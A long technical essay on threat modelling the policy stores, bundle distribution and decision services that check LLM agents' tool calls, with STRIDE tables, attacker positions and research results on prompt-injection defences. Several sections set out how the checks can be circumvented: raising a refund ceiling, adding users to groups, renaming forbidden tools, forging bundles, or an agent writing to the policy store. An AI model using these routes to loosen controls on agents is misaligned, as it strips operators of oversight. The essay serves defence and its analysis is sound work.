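# Threat modelling the control plane of an LLM agent platform: policy stores, policy distribution and decision services

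## What the control plane does and why attackers want it

An LLM agent platform is software that lets language models act through tools. The model writes a request to look up an order, send an email or refund a customer, and the platform carries it out. A model can misread its task or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, so operators check each request before it reaches the tools. Services outside the model store the rules for these checks, distribute them and evaluate each request against them. These services form the platform's control plane. The data plane is the path the tool calls take.

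The pattern is in commercial use. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, has a gateway that intercepts tool calls and a policy engine that evaluates each one before the tool runs, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting the check at the gateway because a language model does not reliably separate commands from data, and so cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits.

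That argument is sound, but it moves the trust to whoever can change the rules, since they can change what every agent behind the gateway may do. Threat modelling the control plane means working out who could do that and how.

### One refund, from the agent to the payment system

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop about a broken kettle, and the support agent decides to refund $120. The model calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The call goes to the enforcement point, the component (usually a gateway) that intercepts tool calls and blocks or allows them. The gateway holds the call and queries the decision service, which determines whether the rules permit the call.

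AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule, written in AWS's policy language, Cedar, that allows only a user named John to process refunds, and only up to $500. To apply this rule, the decision service needs the user name and the refund amount. The user name comes from the access token that John's login produced, and the model cannot alter it. The amount comes from the tool call, which the model writes, so anyone who can steer the model can choose the amount. A real refund rule would also need other facts, called policy data, such as who placed the order or whether John still works in customer support.

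If the decision service permits the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment system. If the service denies the call, the gateway blocks it and the agent gets an error. If the service returns neither decision, a gateway that forwards the call fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

The standard names for these parts come from OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a specification for writing and evaluating access rules. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, is a guide to networks in which no request is trusted just because of its location. It cites XACML as a source for part of its model but divides the work differently.

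| Component | XACML name | Nearest part of the zero-trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Policy enforcement point (PEP) | Policy enforcement point |
| Decision service | Policy decision point (PDP) | Policy engine and policy administrator together |
| Source of policy data | Policy information point (PIP) | Identity, device and threat feeds |
| Place where authors create rules | Policy administration point (PAP) | None of the core components |

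These similar names are easy to confuse. NIST's policy administrator carries out decisions by configuring enforcement points and issuing session credentials, whereas OASIS's policy administration point creates the rules. Someone who mixes them up will get the wrong list of who can change a rule. "Policy information point" also has two meanings. OASIS uses it for the system that supplies the facts, and NIST's *Architecture and Builds* uses it for the facts themselves. AgentCore's "policy engine" stores the rules as well as evaluating them, so it covers more than the NIST component of the same name.

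NIST also calls for the two planes to be logically separate, with the policy engine and policy administrator on a network that ordinary systems cannot reach directly. The enforcement point is an exception because it must exchange messages with both. On an agent platform, this makes the gateway a possible route into the control plane, because it parses arguments that a model wrote while holding a connection to that plane.

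### One rule, from its author to the decision service

Rules reach the decision service by a different route. In AgentCore, an author can write Cedar directly or describe the rule in English, in which case a language model drafts the Cedar and software checks the draft twice. The first check compares the draft with a schema generated from the descriptions of the available tools, to confirm that the tools and parameters it mentions exist. The second turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for errors such as a condition that nothing can satisfy or that everything satisfies. When the author attaches the rules to a gateway, a further analysis examines them together, and the operation fails if it finds an error.

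The finished rule goes into the policy store, the repository or database that holds the authoritative version. A platform with many decision services must then send copies to all of them, usually as a bundle, which is a versioned package of rules and policy data. OASIS's XACML standard doesn't require a particular distribution method, so each product has its own delivery path and its own way of handling signatures and versions. The receiving end often has a decision cache, which stores earlier answers so that the service doesn't have to evaluate the same request again.

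Errors get in by this route even without an attacker. In AWS's documentation, the stated requirement for the refund rule is a refund of $500 or less, but the Cedar policy permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. This mismatch between intent and rule is harmless and errs on the safe side, but it occurs in a single short rule that the vendor uses as an introductory example.

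Mistakes that loosen a policy are harder to spot. The AWS post on Cedar discusses a discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. An editor adds a second condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The exception now covers fewer cases, so the policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that it used to reject. The edit is easy to misread because adding a condition looks like tightening the policy. Cedar's analysis tool catches the change and labels the new version "more permissive", but it cannot establish whether the change was intended.

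### Four engines and how they decide

Four open-source engines illustrate the main ways of reaching a verdict.

- Open Policy Agent (OPA) runs rules in its own language, Rego, over a structured description of the request and any policy data it has loaded, and returns whatever value the rules define.
- Cedar checks the request against every policy and permits it only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does.
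- OpenFGA looks for a chain of stored relationships ("John belongs to refund staff", "refund staff may refund this shop's orders") that connects the user to the object, following a model of which relations imply others.
- SpiceDB computes a permission by walking a graph of stored relationships, according to a schema that defines which relations grant it.

OpenFGA and SpiceDB both descend from Zanzibar, Google's internal authorization system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes Zanzibar as strongest over large and fairly static graphs of users, groups and objects. With OPA or Cedar, an attacker's obvious target is the text of a rule, and a careful team reviews changes to that text. In a relationship engine, an attacker can grant access by adding one relationship, without changing any rule, and there may be no review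 of that addition at all.

### What a changed rule gives an attacker

Prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that a model will read, makes an agent attempt a bad call. If the check works, it stops most of these attempts. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a monitor that evaluates each tool call against rules in the logic language Datalog. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which tool outputs contain malicious instructions. With only a prompt-based defence, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE's rules reduced this to 0.9%, over five sweeps of 949 attacked runs each.

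*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a proxy that also filters what tools return. In its main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden action completed fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. Both teams tested their own systems, and Millstone and colleagues used mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, so the exact figures call for some caution, though the direction of the effect does not seem to be in doubt.

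If the injection stays the same but an attacker raises the refund ceiling from $500 to $50,000, the decision service works as designed and returns a permit. The attacker no longer has to get past the check, because the policy now allows the call it used to forbid. It allows that call for every agent the rule covers, including agents that no attacker has touched. AWS says teams benefit from setting boundaries once and having them apply across all agents and tools, but a malicious edit applies just as widely.

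The author-side checks would probably not stop it. A ceiling of $50,000 is neither impossible to satisfy nor always true, and it contradicts nothing. A comparison with the old version would report it as more permissive, but would report an increase requested by the finance department the same way. A malicious request to loosen a rule would also probably arrive among many legitimate ones, because strict rules stop agents from completing some of their work. In the AgentDojo test, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% under FORGE.

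Deleting a rule can change access as much as editing one. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026) gives an insurance example in which a broad permit lets every authenticated user call every tool, and a forbid rule then blocks policyholders from the tool that summarises all claims. Deleting the forbid rule restores their access. AWS explains that AgentCore omits from an agent's tool list any tool that the current rules would always refuse, so deleting a prohibition can also add a tool to the list of an agent that had never been shown it. The agent might then start using that tool without disobeying any instructions.

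The decision log offers little help, because each entry records a query, a matching rule and a permit that agree with the policy in force at that moment. The evidence is in the history of the policy store or in the refund totals. NIST warns that an administrator who can configure the policy engine's rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes, and recommends logging every configuration change and making it subject to audit.

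### What the published guarantees take for granted

Designs for controlling agents tend to assume that nobody has tampered with the control plane. Palumbo and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their trusted computing base (the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) contains the code that intercepts tool calls, the machinery that records which earlier events influenced each call, and the monitor that evaluates the rules. They assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended. They also exclude any policy that authorizes actions that could compromise those components, including modifying the policy itself.

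Within those limits, the guarantee is strong. If every relevant call passes through the monitor before it takes effect, and the facts supplied to the rules are accurate, then any call the rules deny will not run, regardless of the model's reasoning or any injected text. The guarantee therefore does not depend on trusting the model, which is the least predictable component in the system.

Everything the guarantee depends on still needs defending, including the text of the rules and the facts they consult. Palumbo and colleagues let policies consult user roles, file classifications and approvals, and a forged role produces a wrong verdict even if the monitor applies the rules correctly. In their drug-safety case study, the approval that unlocks a government database is itself the result of an earlier tool call. The guarantee also depends on the default verdict, which the operator sets for calls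 that no rule allows or denies, and on closing routes around the monitor, such as a raw network connection opened by agent code.

The guarantee excludes policies that let agents alter the policy, a condition that is easy to violate by accident. In another case study, FORGE holds back a coding agent's push to a repository until a static-analysis tool and a secret scanner have checked the edits. If the same repository also holds the access rules, as it might in a small company, a push that passes both scans can rewrite those rules. The guarantee then no longer covers the deployment, although nothing in the monitor has failed.

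Millstone and colleagues set nearly the same boundary for their threat model. Their attacker cannot modify policy state, impersonate another agent or bypass the proxy, and they put a compromised proxy, malicious policy authors and supply-chain attacks out of scope. Their design limits some of the damage. The data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum grant, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it. A tampered agent policy therefore cannot exceed the owner's ceiling, although a tampered owner policy could raise it. An identity failure does less damage than a tampered owner policy, because an agent that lost its registered identity could escape its own restrictions but still could not exceed the ceiling. They require the path to close when identity fails.

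Every security proof rests on trust assumptions, and these papers state theirs plainly, so none of this is a defect in the research. But "formally guaranteed" in a product description does not mean that the rules themselves are safe.

### What agents change

Ordinary web services have used policy engines for years, and much of what protects them also applies to agent platforms. One difference is speed. A hypothetical platform has 30 gateways, each with its own decision service that polls for a new policy bundle at least every 20 seconds. The platform handles 50 tool calls a second, and a busy agent makes 2 calls a second. If an attacker publishes a bad rule, all 30 gateways are likely to be using it within about 20 seconds. Ten minutes later, they will have evaluated about 30,000 calls under that rule.

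An agent's speed can also make a rule inadequate even when no one has tampered with it. A limit of $500 per refund was a sensible control on a clerk, but a busy agent that requests $499 each time stays within the limit and pays out just under $60,000 a minute. A rule about single calls does not limit the running total, which is the amount that matters.

Evaluation speed seems to be a smaller concern than network delay. In a replay test on a prepared engine, FORGE's monitor sustained about 24,000 decisions a second, 480 times what the invented platform needs. A remote decision service adds network delay to every call, which is a reason to cache.

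Authorization is harder when agents delegate. A person asks a planning agent for something, the planner passes part of the job to a second agent, and the second agent calls a tool. Tallam argues that existing engines reduce this chain to one member, typically the most recent caller, and so lose the information needed to judge whether the whole chain has the authority it is using. Tallam proposes computing that authority as the intersection of the members' permissions. If the person may refund up to $500 and read orders, and the second agent may refund any amount but read nothing, the chain may refund up to $500 and do nothing else. Tallam argues for the design's properties without formally proving them. If a platform adopts the design, its decision service will also rely on each link in the chain, which an attacker could try to forge.

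Tallam also complains that these engines judge every request in isolation, but this is less true now that AgentCore accepts rules in a second language, Dogwood, that can depend on earlier events in a session. Such a rule can require an approval before a transfer, or keep a running total under a budget. It would stop the $499 refunds, at least within one session, but it also makes the session's history part of what the control plane has to protect.

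Some tools let an agent reach the control plane itself. NIST anticipated this risk for software agents that administer networks. An attacker might trick such an agent into a task that the attacker has no right to perform, and the agent may need only an API key where a human administrator would need a second factor. Tools of this kind exist for AgentCore. PolicyLayer's *policy_list*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue and so a weak source, attributes a tool of that name to an AWS server that agents can connect to. The catalogue rates the tool low-risk because it only reads, and calls read-only tools generally safe to allow by default. That is poor advice for this tool, because an attacker can use access policies to see which accounts are worth compromising. NIST wants these policies under the most restrictive access rules, open only to designated administrator accounts.

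## How to map the system and rank its threats

According to Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Microsoft first wrote down a threat modelling method in 1999 and later settled on four steps: draw the system, list the threats, choose a response to each, and check the result.

Nobody has shown that this method is the best one. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues concede in *Threat Modeling* that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Shostack claims only that Microsoft's approach is useful. The method's main advantage is that engineers who aren't security specialists can follow it, and a second person can check each step.

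### List the assets

The work starts with a list of everything an attacker could read, change or destroy to affect what agents may do. On a control plane, the list has at least six entries:

- the rules, both in the policy store and in every copy of it
- the policy data, such as the list of staff who may issue refunds
- the signing keys, because decision services accept a bundle on the strength of its signature
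- the engine configuration, meaning the settings that tell a decision service where to fetch bundles, which key to check them against and what to answer when no rule applies
- the decision caches, because gateways will act on a false answer stored there
- the logs, which may be the only record of why a call went through

An attacker who changes the bundle address and the trusted key on a decision service can give it new rules without touching the policy store. These settings are part of the engine configuration, which is easy to leave out of a threat model because it looks like routine setup.

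Each entry should have a version. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) or a signed version for the policy, prompt templates, tool descriptions and model. An investigator can then work out what was running when a particular call went through.

### Draw the flows and mark the boundaries

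Threat modellers usually draw a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: running code, stored data, flows between elements, and the people and systems outside the designer's control. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

Hernan and colleagues offer some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it. Data can't go straight from a person to a disk, so the diagram must show a program between them. Similar elements inside one trust boundary can share a symbol, so 30 identical gateways can be drawn as one, labelled with the number.

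A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that have different privileges. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

The table below maps the invented platform with 30 gateways, called the example platform from here on. Its gateways cache answers for 60 seconds, and its access tokens are valid for 300 seconds.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries | Boundary |
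|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy authors (staff and tenants) | Policy store | New and edited rules | Authoring |
| 2 | Staff, order and identity systems | Policy data store | Roles, ownership, group membership | Authoring |
| 3 | Policy store and policy data store | Build pipeline | Approved rules and current facts | Build |
| 4 | Build pipeline | Signing service | A bundle to sign; the signature comes back | Build |
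| 5 | Build pipeline | Bundle server | Signed bundle | Delivery |
| 6 | Bundle server | Decision services | Bundle, on polls at most 20 seconds apart | Delivery |
| 7 | Administrators | Gateways and decision services | Engine configuration and gateway settings | Administration |
| 8 | Identity provider | Agents | Access tokens | Agent |
| 9 | Agents | Gateways | Tool calls, each with a token | Agent |
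| 10 | Gateway | Its own decision service | Query; the answer comes back and enters the cache | Decision |
| 11 | Gateways | Tools | Permitted calls; results come back | Tool |
| 12 | Gateways and decision services | Log store | Decision records | Logging |
| 13 | Log store | Security staff | Records and alerts | Logging |

Flow 13 is included because the diagram must show who reads stored data. Hernan and colleagues give a bad example, a first draft in which data goes into a database and nobody reads it. The reader matters even if a designer considers the reading out of scope, because the reader is another party who could leak the data or tamper with it.

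The decision boundary on flow 10 is there because the gateway is more exposed than its decision service, and a flaw in the gateway shouldn't automatically give control of the decision service. The boundary is debatable, since the two may well share a machine and some designers would draw no boundary between programs on the same host.

Real deployments have more parts than the table shows. *OPA Istio KMS*, a worked example of OPA running beside a network proxy, lists nine components. They include a key service, a cloud role that lets OPA read the bundle storage, and an identity provider that confirms OPA's identity when it requests that role. The role also lets OPA verify bundle signatures. If it let OPA create them too, an attacker who broke into one decision service could sign bundles that all the others would accept.

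### List where an attacker could start

The modeller lists the positions an attacker could start from and, for each one, writes down what access the attacker already has and which flows that access touches. This is more practical than telling engineers to "think like an attacker". Shostack found that this advice meant nothing to many of them, and compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

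- An outside caller has no account, or only a customer's. They can send text that an agent will read, and they can try any service that someone has exposed to the network by mistake.
- A hijacked agent holds a valid token and makes calls on flow 9. It can also work out the rules by trying calls and noting which ones fail, a threat that Millstone and colleagues leave out of scope for their proxy.
- A malicious tenant is a customer organisation that shares the platform and has every right to write its own rules on flow 1. Its aim is to write rules or data that affect another tenant.
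- A compromised gateway sees every call and token that passes through it. It can skip the check for its own traffic, and it has a connection to a decision service.
- An insider works for the operator and starts with real permissions on flows 1, 2 or 7. NIST points out that attackers who want money may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's.
- A compromised build pipeline can change rules after the reviewers have approved them and then have the result signed.

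What an attacker gains by compromising a gateway depends on the design. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes a gateway for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway enforces five categories of control, including authentication, sandboxing and policy. This makes the controls consistent across an organisation, but an attacker who takes over the gateway can switch off all five.

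Research on agent security mostly deals with the hijacked agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), for example, studies attacks that succeed without breaking into the trusted computing base. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing agents' actions, excludes privileged human operators from its trusted components but also lists stopping misuse by privileged people as a non-goal. Anyone who adopts such a system therefore has to add misuse by administrators to the threat model.

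### Ask six questions of every flow

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. The definitions below paraphrase Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the questions apply them to flow 6, which delivers new bundles to the decision services.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Question about flow 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | Could another machine pose as the bundle server? |
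| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Could someone alter a bundle on the server or on its way? |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Could whoever published a bundle plausibly deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong people | Who can download a bundle and read which staff may issue refunds? |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Could a huge bundle fill a decision service's memory, or could someone block updates? |
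| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | Could a bundle for one tenant set rules for the others? |

Hernan and colleagues check running code for all six STRIDE threats, flows and stored data for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and people and outside systems for spoofing and repudiation. Shostack adds repudiation for logs. Checking a flow for all six threats therefore means examining both of its ends as well. This is close to a variant that draft guidelines from UC Davis call STRIDE-per-interaction.

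Flow 2 shows why policy data needs the same treatment as rules. Hernan and colleagues analyse a system that collects figures from a list of salespeople. An attacker who adds a name to the list can submit false data, and one who removes a name stops a real salesperson from reporting. The example platform's list of refund staff has the same two weaknesses. Hernan and colleagues classify the removal as tampering, but they admit that others might call it denial of service and advise readers not to worry much about the label.

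*ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that STRIDE is a poor fit for AI agents and adds a seventh category for attacks specific to them. The new category may help with a threat model of the agent itself, but it adds little for the control plane, because the list of attacker positions already includes a hijacked agent, and whatever that agent does to the control plane falls under the original six categories. ASTRIDE also uses vision-language models to generate threats automatically from a diagram. This could save a lot of time, but a tool that starts from a diagram cannot find threats on flows missing from it.

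### Give each assumption an owner and a test

Many of the answers will be "that can't happen, because...". Whatever follows "because" is an assumption, and it belongs in the threat model with the name of a team that will keep it true and a test that would show if it had stopped being true. A few from the example platform:

| Assumption | Owner | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach tools only through a gateway | Network team | Call the payment system directly from an agent's sandbox. The connection fails. |
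| Gateways take the user's name from the token, never from the tool call | Gateway team | Send a call whose arguments name another user. The verdict stays the same. |
| Decision services reject bundles without a valid signature | Platform team | Offer an unsigned bundle to a test service. It keeps its old rules and raises an alert. |
| Only administrators can change engine configuration | Platform team | Try a change from a gateway's account and from a developer's. Both attempts fail. |
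| No agent can write to the policy store | Security team | Attempt an edit with a coding agent's credentials. The store refuses it. |

The tests need repeating because systems change. Hernan and colleagues describe a flow that looks safe because the program and its database seem to be on the same machine. If the database is actually on another machine, data that seemed to stay inside the boundary crosses a network. The same would happen to flow 10 if an operator moved the decision services to their own servers to save memory.

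### What published threat models cover

Two documents show how much the result depends on where the modeller draws the edge of the system. The older is by Narkar (2019), in *OPA security self-assessment*, prepared for a security review by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. Narkar lists these weaknesses that an attacker could exploit:

- OPA starts with no policies or data, so an attacker may get through while it is still loading.
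- By default, it puts no restriction on the interface for reading and changing policies and data.
- An insecure environment can undermine OPA, whatever its rules.
- Someone who controls the bundle server, or the connection to it, can change the rules or send a bundle big enough to crash OPA.
- OPA trusts that the policies and data it receives are authentic.
- Some rules depend on the current state of a cluster, and a quick series of requests can get ahead of the updates to that state.
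- Policies for different components can interact in ways their authors didn't intend.

This is a good list for flows 6, 7 and 10, and it describes the defaults openly. The assessment also found that decision logs could contain usernames and passwords, and OPA's developers responded by letting users mask those fields.

The assessment leaves out almost all of the upstream half of the example platform because, as Narkar explains, OPA's stated non-goals include providing a control plane for managing and distributing policies. OPA offers tools for building one, and whoever builds it is responsible for the threats on flows 1 to 5. Narkar recommends that users sign their policies with a mechanism of their choice, but the assessment doesn't discuss who holds the key or how a reviewer would catch a bad rule. Some details are also out of date. OPA now has its own command for signing bundles, which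 *OPA Istio KMS* demonstrates.

Microsoft (2026) announced the second system, the Agent Governance Toolkit, on 2 April 2026. The open-source software checks agents' actions against policies and was still a public preview that month, according to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*. The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four trust boundaries: from humans to agents, between agents, from agents to tools, and from agents to what it calls the platform control plane.

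Readers comparing documents can easily misread that last name, because Microsoft uses it for package registries, build and release systems, audit systems and deployment targets. Policies and configuration enter at the first boundary, together with users' prompts. A customer asking about a kettle therefore crosses the same boundary as an administrator rewriting the refund rule, although the administrator has far more power. The main threats Microsoft names at that boundary are prompt injection, social engineering and unsafe approvals.

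Microsoft lists altered policies as a tampering threat. One of its mitigations is policy interception, but this can't help much, because the toolkit would intercept each call and then apply the altered policy to it. Signed attestations, also on the list, are more relevant. Microsoft's attack-surface examples for policy files are unsafe defaults, drift and malformed documents, all of which could happen by accident.

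The four boundaries also leave out an important one. Microsoft's *Architecture* places the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, and recommends a separate container for each agent with the governance code inside. The container protects other agents and the host, but it doesn't protect the governance code from the agent in the same container. An attacker who gets the agent to run arbitrary Python in that process could probably reach the policy engine too. On the example platform, the same attacker would still have to get through a gateway.

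Microsoft is more open about the risks that remain. The first on its list is a policy that is valid but too permissive, such as the $50,000 refund ceiling, although Microsoft treats this as misconfiguration. Others are human approvers who decide badly under time pressure and tools that behave unsafely within their permitted scope. Agent identifiers also have different prefixes in the Python and .NET versions than in the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions, so a rule that blocks agents by prefix can miss half of them.

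Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes another risk, leftover credentials. In its example, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, when an attacker takes over the agent and gains access to email as well. The document also states that the audit log records attempts and doesn't verify whether an action succeeded, while *Securing MCP* describes the same logs as recording execution outcomes. A team that plans to measure damage from those logs should find out which description fits its version. The threat model also lists settings that leave agents running without effective rules.

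RuleHub's *High-Level Threat Model*, a less well-known document, fills much of the gap between the two. It follows a catalogue of policies from the contributor's computer through the repository, build system and release server to the consumer. Among the gaps it lists is that consumers have no explicit check for freshness, so an attacker could replay an old bundle that still has a valid signature. But it leaves runtime evaluation out of scope, and its STRIDE table wrongly uses R for replay and malicious rules and I for inconsistent or incomplete data, so repudiation and information disclosure have no entries. RuleHub deliberately excludes confidentiality because its policies are public, whereas a company's refund rules usually are not.

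Together, the three documents cover most of the example platform, but none lists the decision cache as a target or examines in detail the accounts of the people who run the control plane.

### Rank the threats without inventing probabilities

A thorough model may contain a hundred threats, and no team can fix them all at once. Teams can rank them by four properties: how many decisions a threat affects (its reach), how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo the damage, and what access the attacker needs first.

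Reach and duration determine how many decisions an attacker controls. A forged bundle that all 30 gateways accept governs all 50 decisions a second, or 30,000 in ten minutes. One compromised decision service affects about 1,000 in the same time, assuming traffic is spread evenly. Only a small fraction of these decisions may be harmful. For example, a forged bundle that changes only the refund rule does not affect calls that look up orders.

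| Threat | Access needed | Reach | How long it lasts | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged bundle accepted everywhere | Use of the signing key, or control of the build pipeline | 30,000 decisions in ten minutes | Until the services fetch a good bundle | Rules are easy to restore; sent emails and leaked data are not |
| One compromised decision service | Control of one host | About 1,000 decisions in ten minutes | Until someone rebuilds the host; a new bundle may not help | As above, for one gateway's traffic |
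| False entry in the list of refund staff | Write access to the staff system | Up to 1,200 calls in ten minutes from one busy agent | Until someone checks the list, perhaps months | Delete the entry, then reclaim the refunds one by one |
| Stolen access token | One token | Up to 600 calls from one busy agent | 300 seconds, unless a cached answer outlives the token | Depends on what the user could do |

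The forged bundle belongs at the top. The false entry probably comes next, above the compromised decision service. Both could affect a similar number of decisions in ten minutes, so that count alone doesn't separate them. But adding a name to a staff list requires no break-in, many people may have permission to do it, and the change may go unnoticed for a long time.

Adding a probability to each row and multiplying would make the ranking depend entirely on who guessed the probabilities. In the example platform, the forged bundle affects 30 times as many decisions as the compromised decision service. If the team guesses that the second attack is 20 times as likely as the first, the forged bundle ranks first. If it guesses 40 times, the compromised service ranks first. Hardly any team has evidence that could tell 20 from 40. Microsoft tried something similar with a scoring scheme called DREAD,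 which Shostack criticises for adding up numbers without defining their scales, making a judgement look like a calculation.

Treating attacks as random events is also a problem because, as Hernan and colleagues explain, an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that trigger a flaw, even one that would appear by chance only once in a billion requests.

Likelihood still matters, because a ranking by damage alone would put catastrophes first, however impractical they are. The access column partly reflects likelihood, and anyone can check it against the list of accounts. Where real frequencies exist, as they may for server outages, the team should use them.

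Each threat then needs a response. Shostack gives four, in order of preference: redesign the system to eliminate the threat, apply a standard defence, devise a special one (with caution), or accept the risk under a stated policy. For a management interface that agents can reach, redesign might mean removing it from their network, and a standard defence would be requiring a login. Shostack also suggests filing threats as bugs and defences as features, because developers already know how to handle both.

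### Signs of a poor threat model

A reviewer of another team's threat model can start with the policy engine. If it is a single box labelled "trusted", the modeller has ignored most of what could go wrong with the rules, facts, cache and settings inside it. Some threat models omit the engine entirely. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to five components of MCP, including the authorization server, but none of them is a policy store or a decision service. That is reasonable for MCP itself, because, as Microsoft notes in *Securing MCP*, it has no built-in point where policy is evaluated. A team that copies the diagram for a platform with a policy engine has to add those components.

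Another bad sign is a diagram with no flow for policy updates. Access control diagrams tend to show the request going to the engine and the decision coming back, but not how the rules got there. *OPA Istio KMS* is careful about keys and cloud roles, but it shows OPA fetching bundles from storage without showing what puts them there. It is a deployment example, but in a threat model the same omission would hide flows 1 to 5, and with them the threats from an insider and a compromised build pipeline.

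Engine configuration should have its own entry, separate from the rules. A reviewer can check this by asking the team what would happen if someone pointed one decision service at a different bundle server and replaced the key that the service trusts. If the team answers that reviewers approve every change to the policy store, it hasn't modelled flow 7.

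## Who can change the policies and the facts they rely on

On the example platform, rules enter the control plane on flow 1 and policy data enters on flow 2. Anyone who can write to either flow can change what agents may do. A bundle's signature doesn't prevent this, because it covers whatever rules and data the pipeline received.

### Five ways to let one refund through

Suppose the shop lets members of its refunds group issue refunds under $500. In Cedar, the rule takes three lines:

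```
permit (principal in Group::"refunds",
        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

The principal is the user the agent is acting for, and the context holds details of the call. An attacker has at least five ways to make a forbidden refund succeed.

| Change | Example | Why reviewers may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the rule | Raise 500 to 50,000 | It looks like an ordinary business request |
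| Edit the policy data | Add Dana from marketing to the refunds group | The rule's text stays the same |
| Change a schema or tool name | Give the refund tool a quantity argument | The tool's developers treat it as a feature, and the policy team may never hear of it |
| Add an exception | Exempt urgent refunds from the limit | It looks narrow and temporary |
| Use an interface that skips review | Write a rule straight into a running decision service | Nobody receives a change request |

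The quantity argument is dangerous because the rule checks only the amount. If the updated tool pays that amount once per item, the decision service permits a call for $499 and 100 items because 499 is less than 500, and the tool pays out $49,900.

For this reason, Millstone and colleagues treat tool schemas as part of the security configuration. They want each schema to have a named owner, ship with the policies that depend on it, and be reviewed again whenever a field changes meaning. Many tools don't have a full schema to review. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count by Shi and colleagues in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared what their output looks like.

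People who control server or tool names can also change what a policy permits. r33drichards' *Security policies (OPA/Rego)* documents a small open-source MCP server whose example rules match on these names. One rule permits the tool "add" on the server "math", and another permits every tool on the server "utils". Anyone who can add a refund tool to "utils", or register a payment server under that name, can get its calls permitted without changing a rule.

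Renaming a tool can also disable the rule that forbids it. If a broad rule permits every tool and a second rule forbids one tool by name, the second rule stops matching when that tool is renamed, and the tool is then permitted. A team can test for this by renaming a forbidden tool in a staging copy and calling it. The call should still fail, or the policy check should report a rule that names an unknown tool.

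Interfaces that let people change policies or data without review are easy to overlook because each has a legitimate use. OPA accepts new rules and data over its management interface, which Narkar says operators can configure to authenticate and authorize requests. People may also be able to make changes through a storage bucket or a cloud console. A team can list every credential with write access to any of these and try a harmless change with each one. No change should take effect without a second person's approval.

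### Adding a name has the same effect as editing the rule

If someone adds Dana to the refunds group, the decision service permits Dana's refunds just as if the rule ended with "or the user is Dana". The group change may have wider effects, because it applies to every other rule that mentions the group. But a policy engineer would probably question a rule that named Dana, whereas adding Dana to the group may require only a help-desk ticket.

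Narkar's assessment of OPA contains a similar case, in which an example rule lets managers see the salaries of the people who report to them. The rule relies on a table of who manages whom, so anyone who can write to that table can add themselves as a colleague's manager and read the colleague's salary.

Groups can contain other groups, so a single edit can change many users' permissions. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a paper on verified tools for analysing Cedar policies, explains that Cedar's "in" test covers everything a user belongs to, directly or indirectly. If an attacker makes the all-staff group a member of the refunds group, every employee can issue refunds.

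Deleting data can also grant access. For example, removing a name from a list of suspended accounts restores the account. Deletion can also make a Cedar forbid rule fail with an error. Under Torlak's definition of a Cedar verdict, a policy matches a request only if its evaluation returns true, so the failed rule does not block the request.

Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders whose customer record carries a fraud flag. If an attacker deletes the customer record, the lookup fails, the forbid rule no longer applies and the permit rule still allows the refund. A build step can guard against this by rejecting any bundle in which one record points to another that doesn't exist. Operators can test this by deleting a customer record that an order points to from a staging copy and confirming that the build fails.

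In a post on CNCF's site, Permit.io's team recommends keeping roles out of the rules, so that updating a role never requires editing policy code. This is good advice for readability, but the team's claim that the separation also prevents manipulation through injected data is hard to accept. The separation moves the decision about who gets access into the data, where a review of policy code won't find it.

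### Rules that pass validation and still do harm

A valid rule can be harmful because it covers too much. The "utils" rule may have been reasonable when the server offered only a calendar and a unit converter, but it also covers every tool that anyone adds later. Rules that list the permitted tools by name don't have this problem, but someone has to edit them for each new tool.

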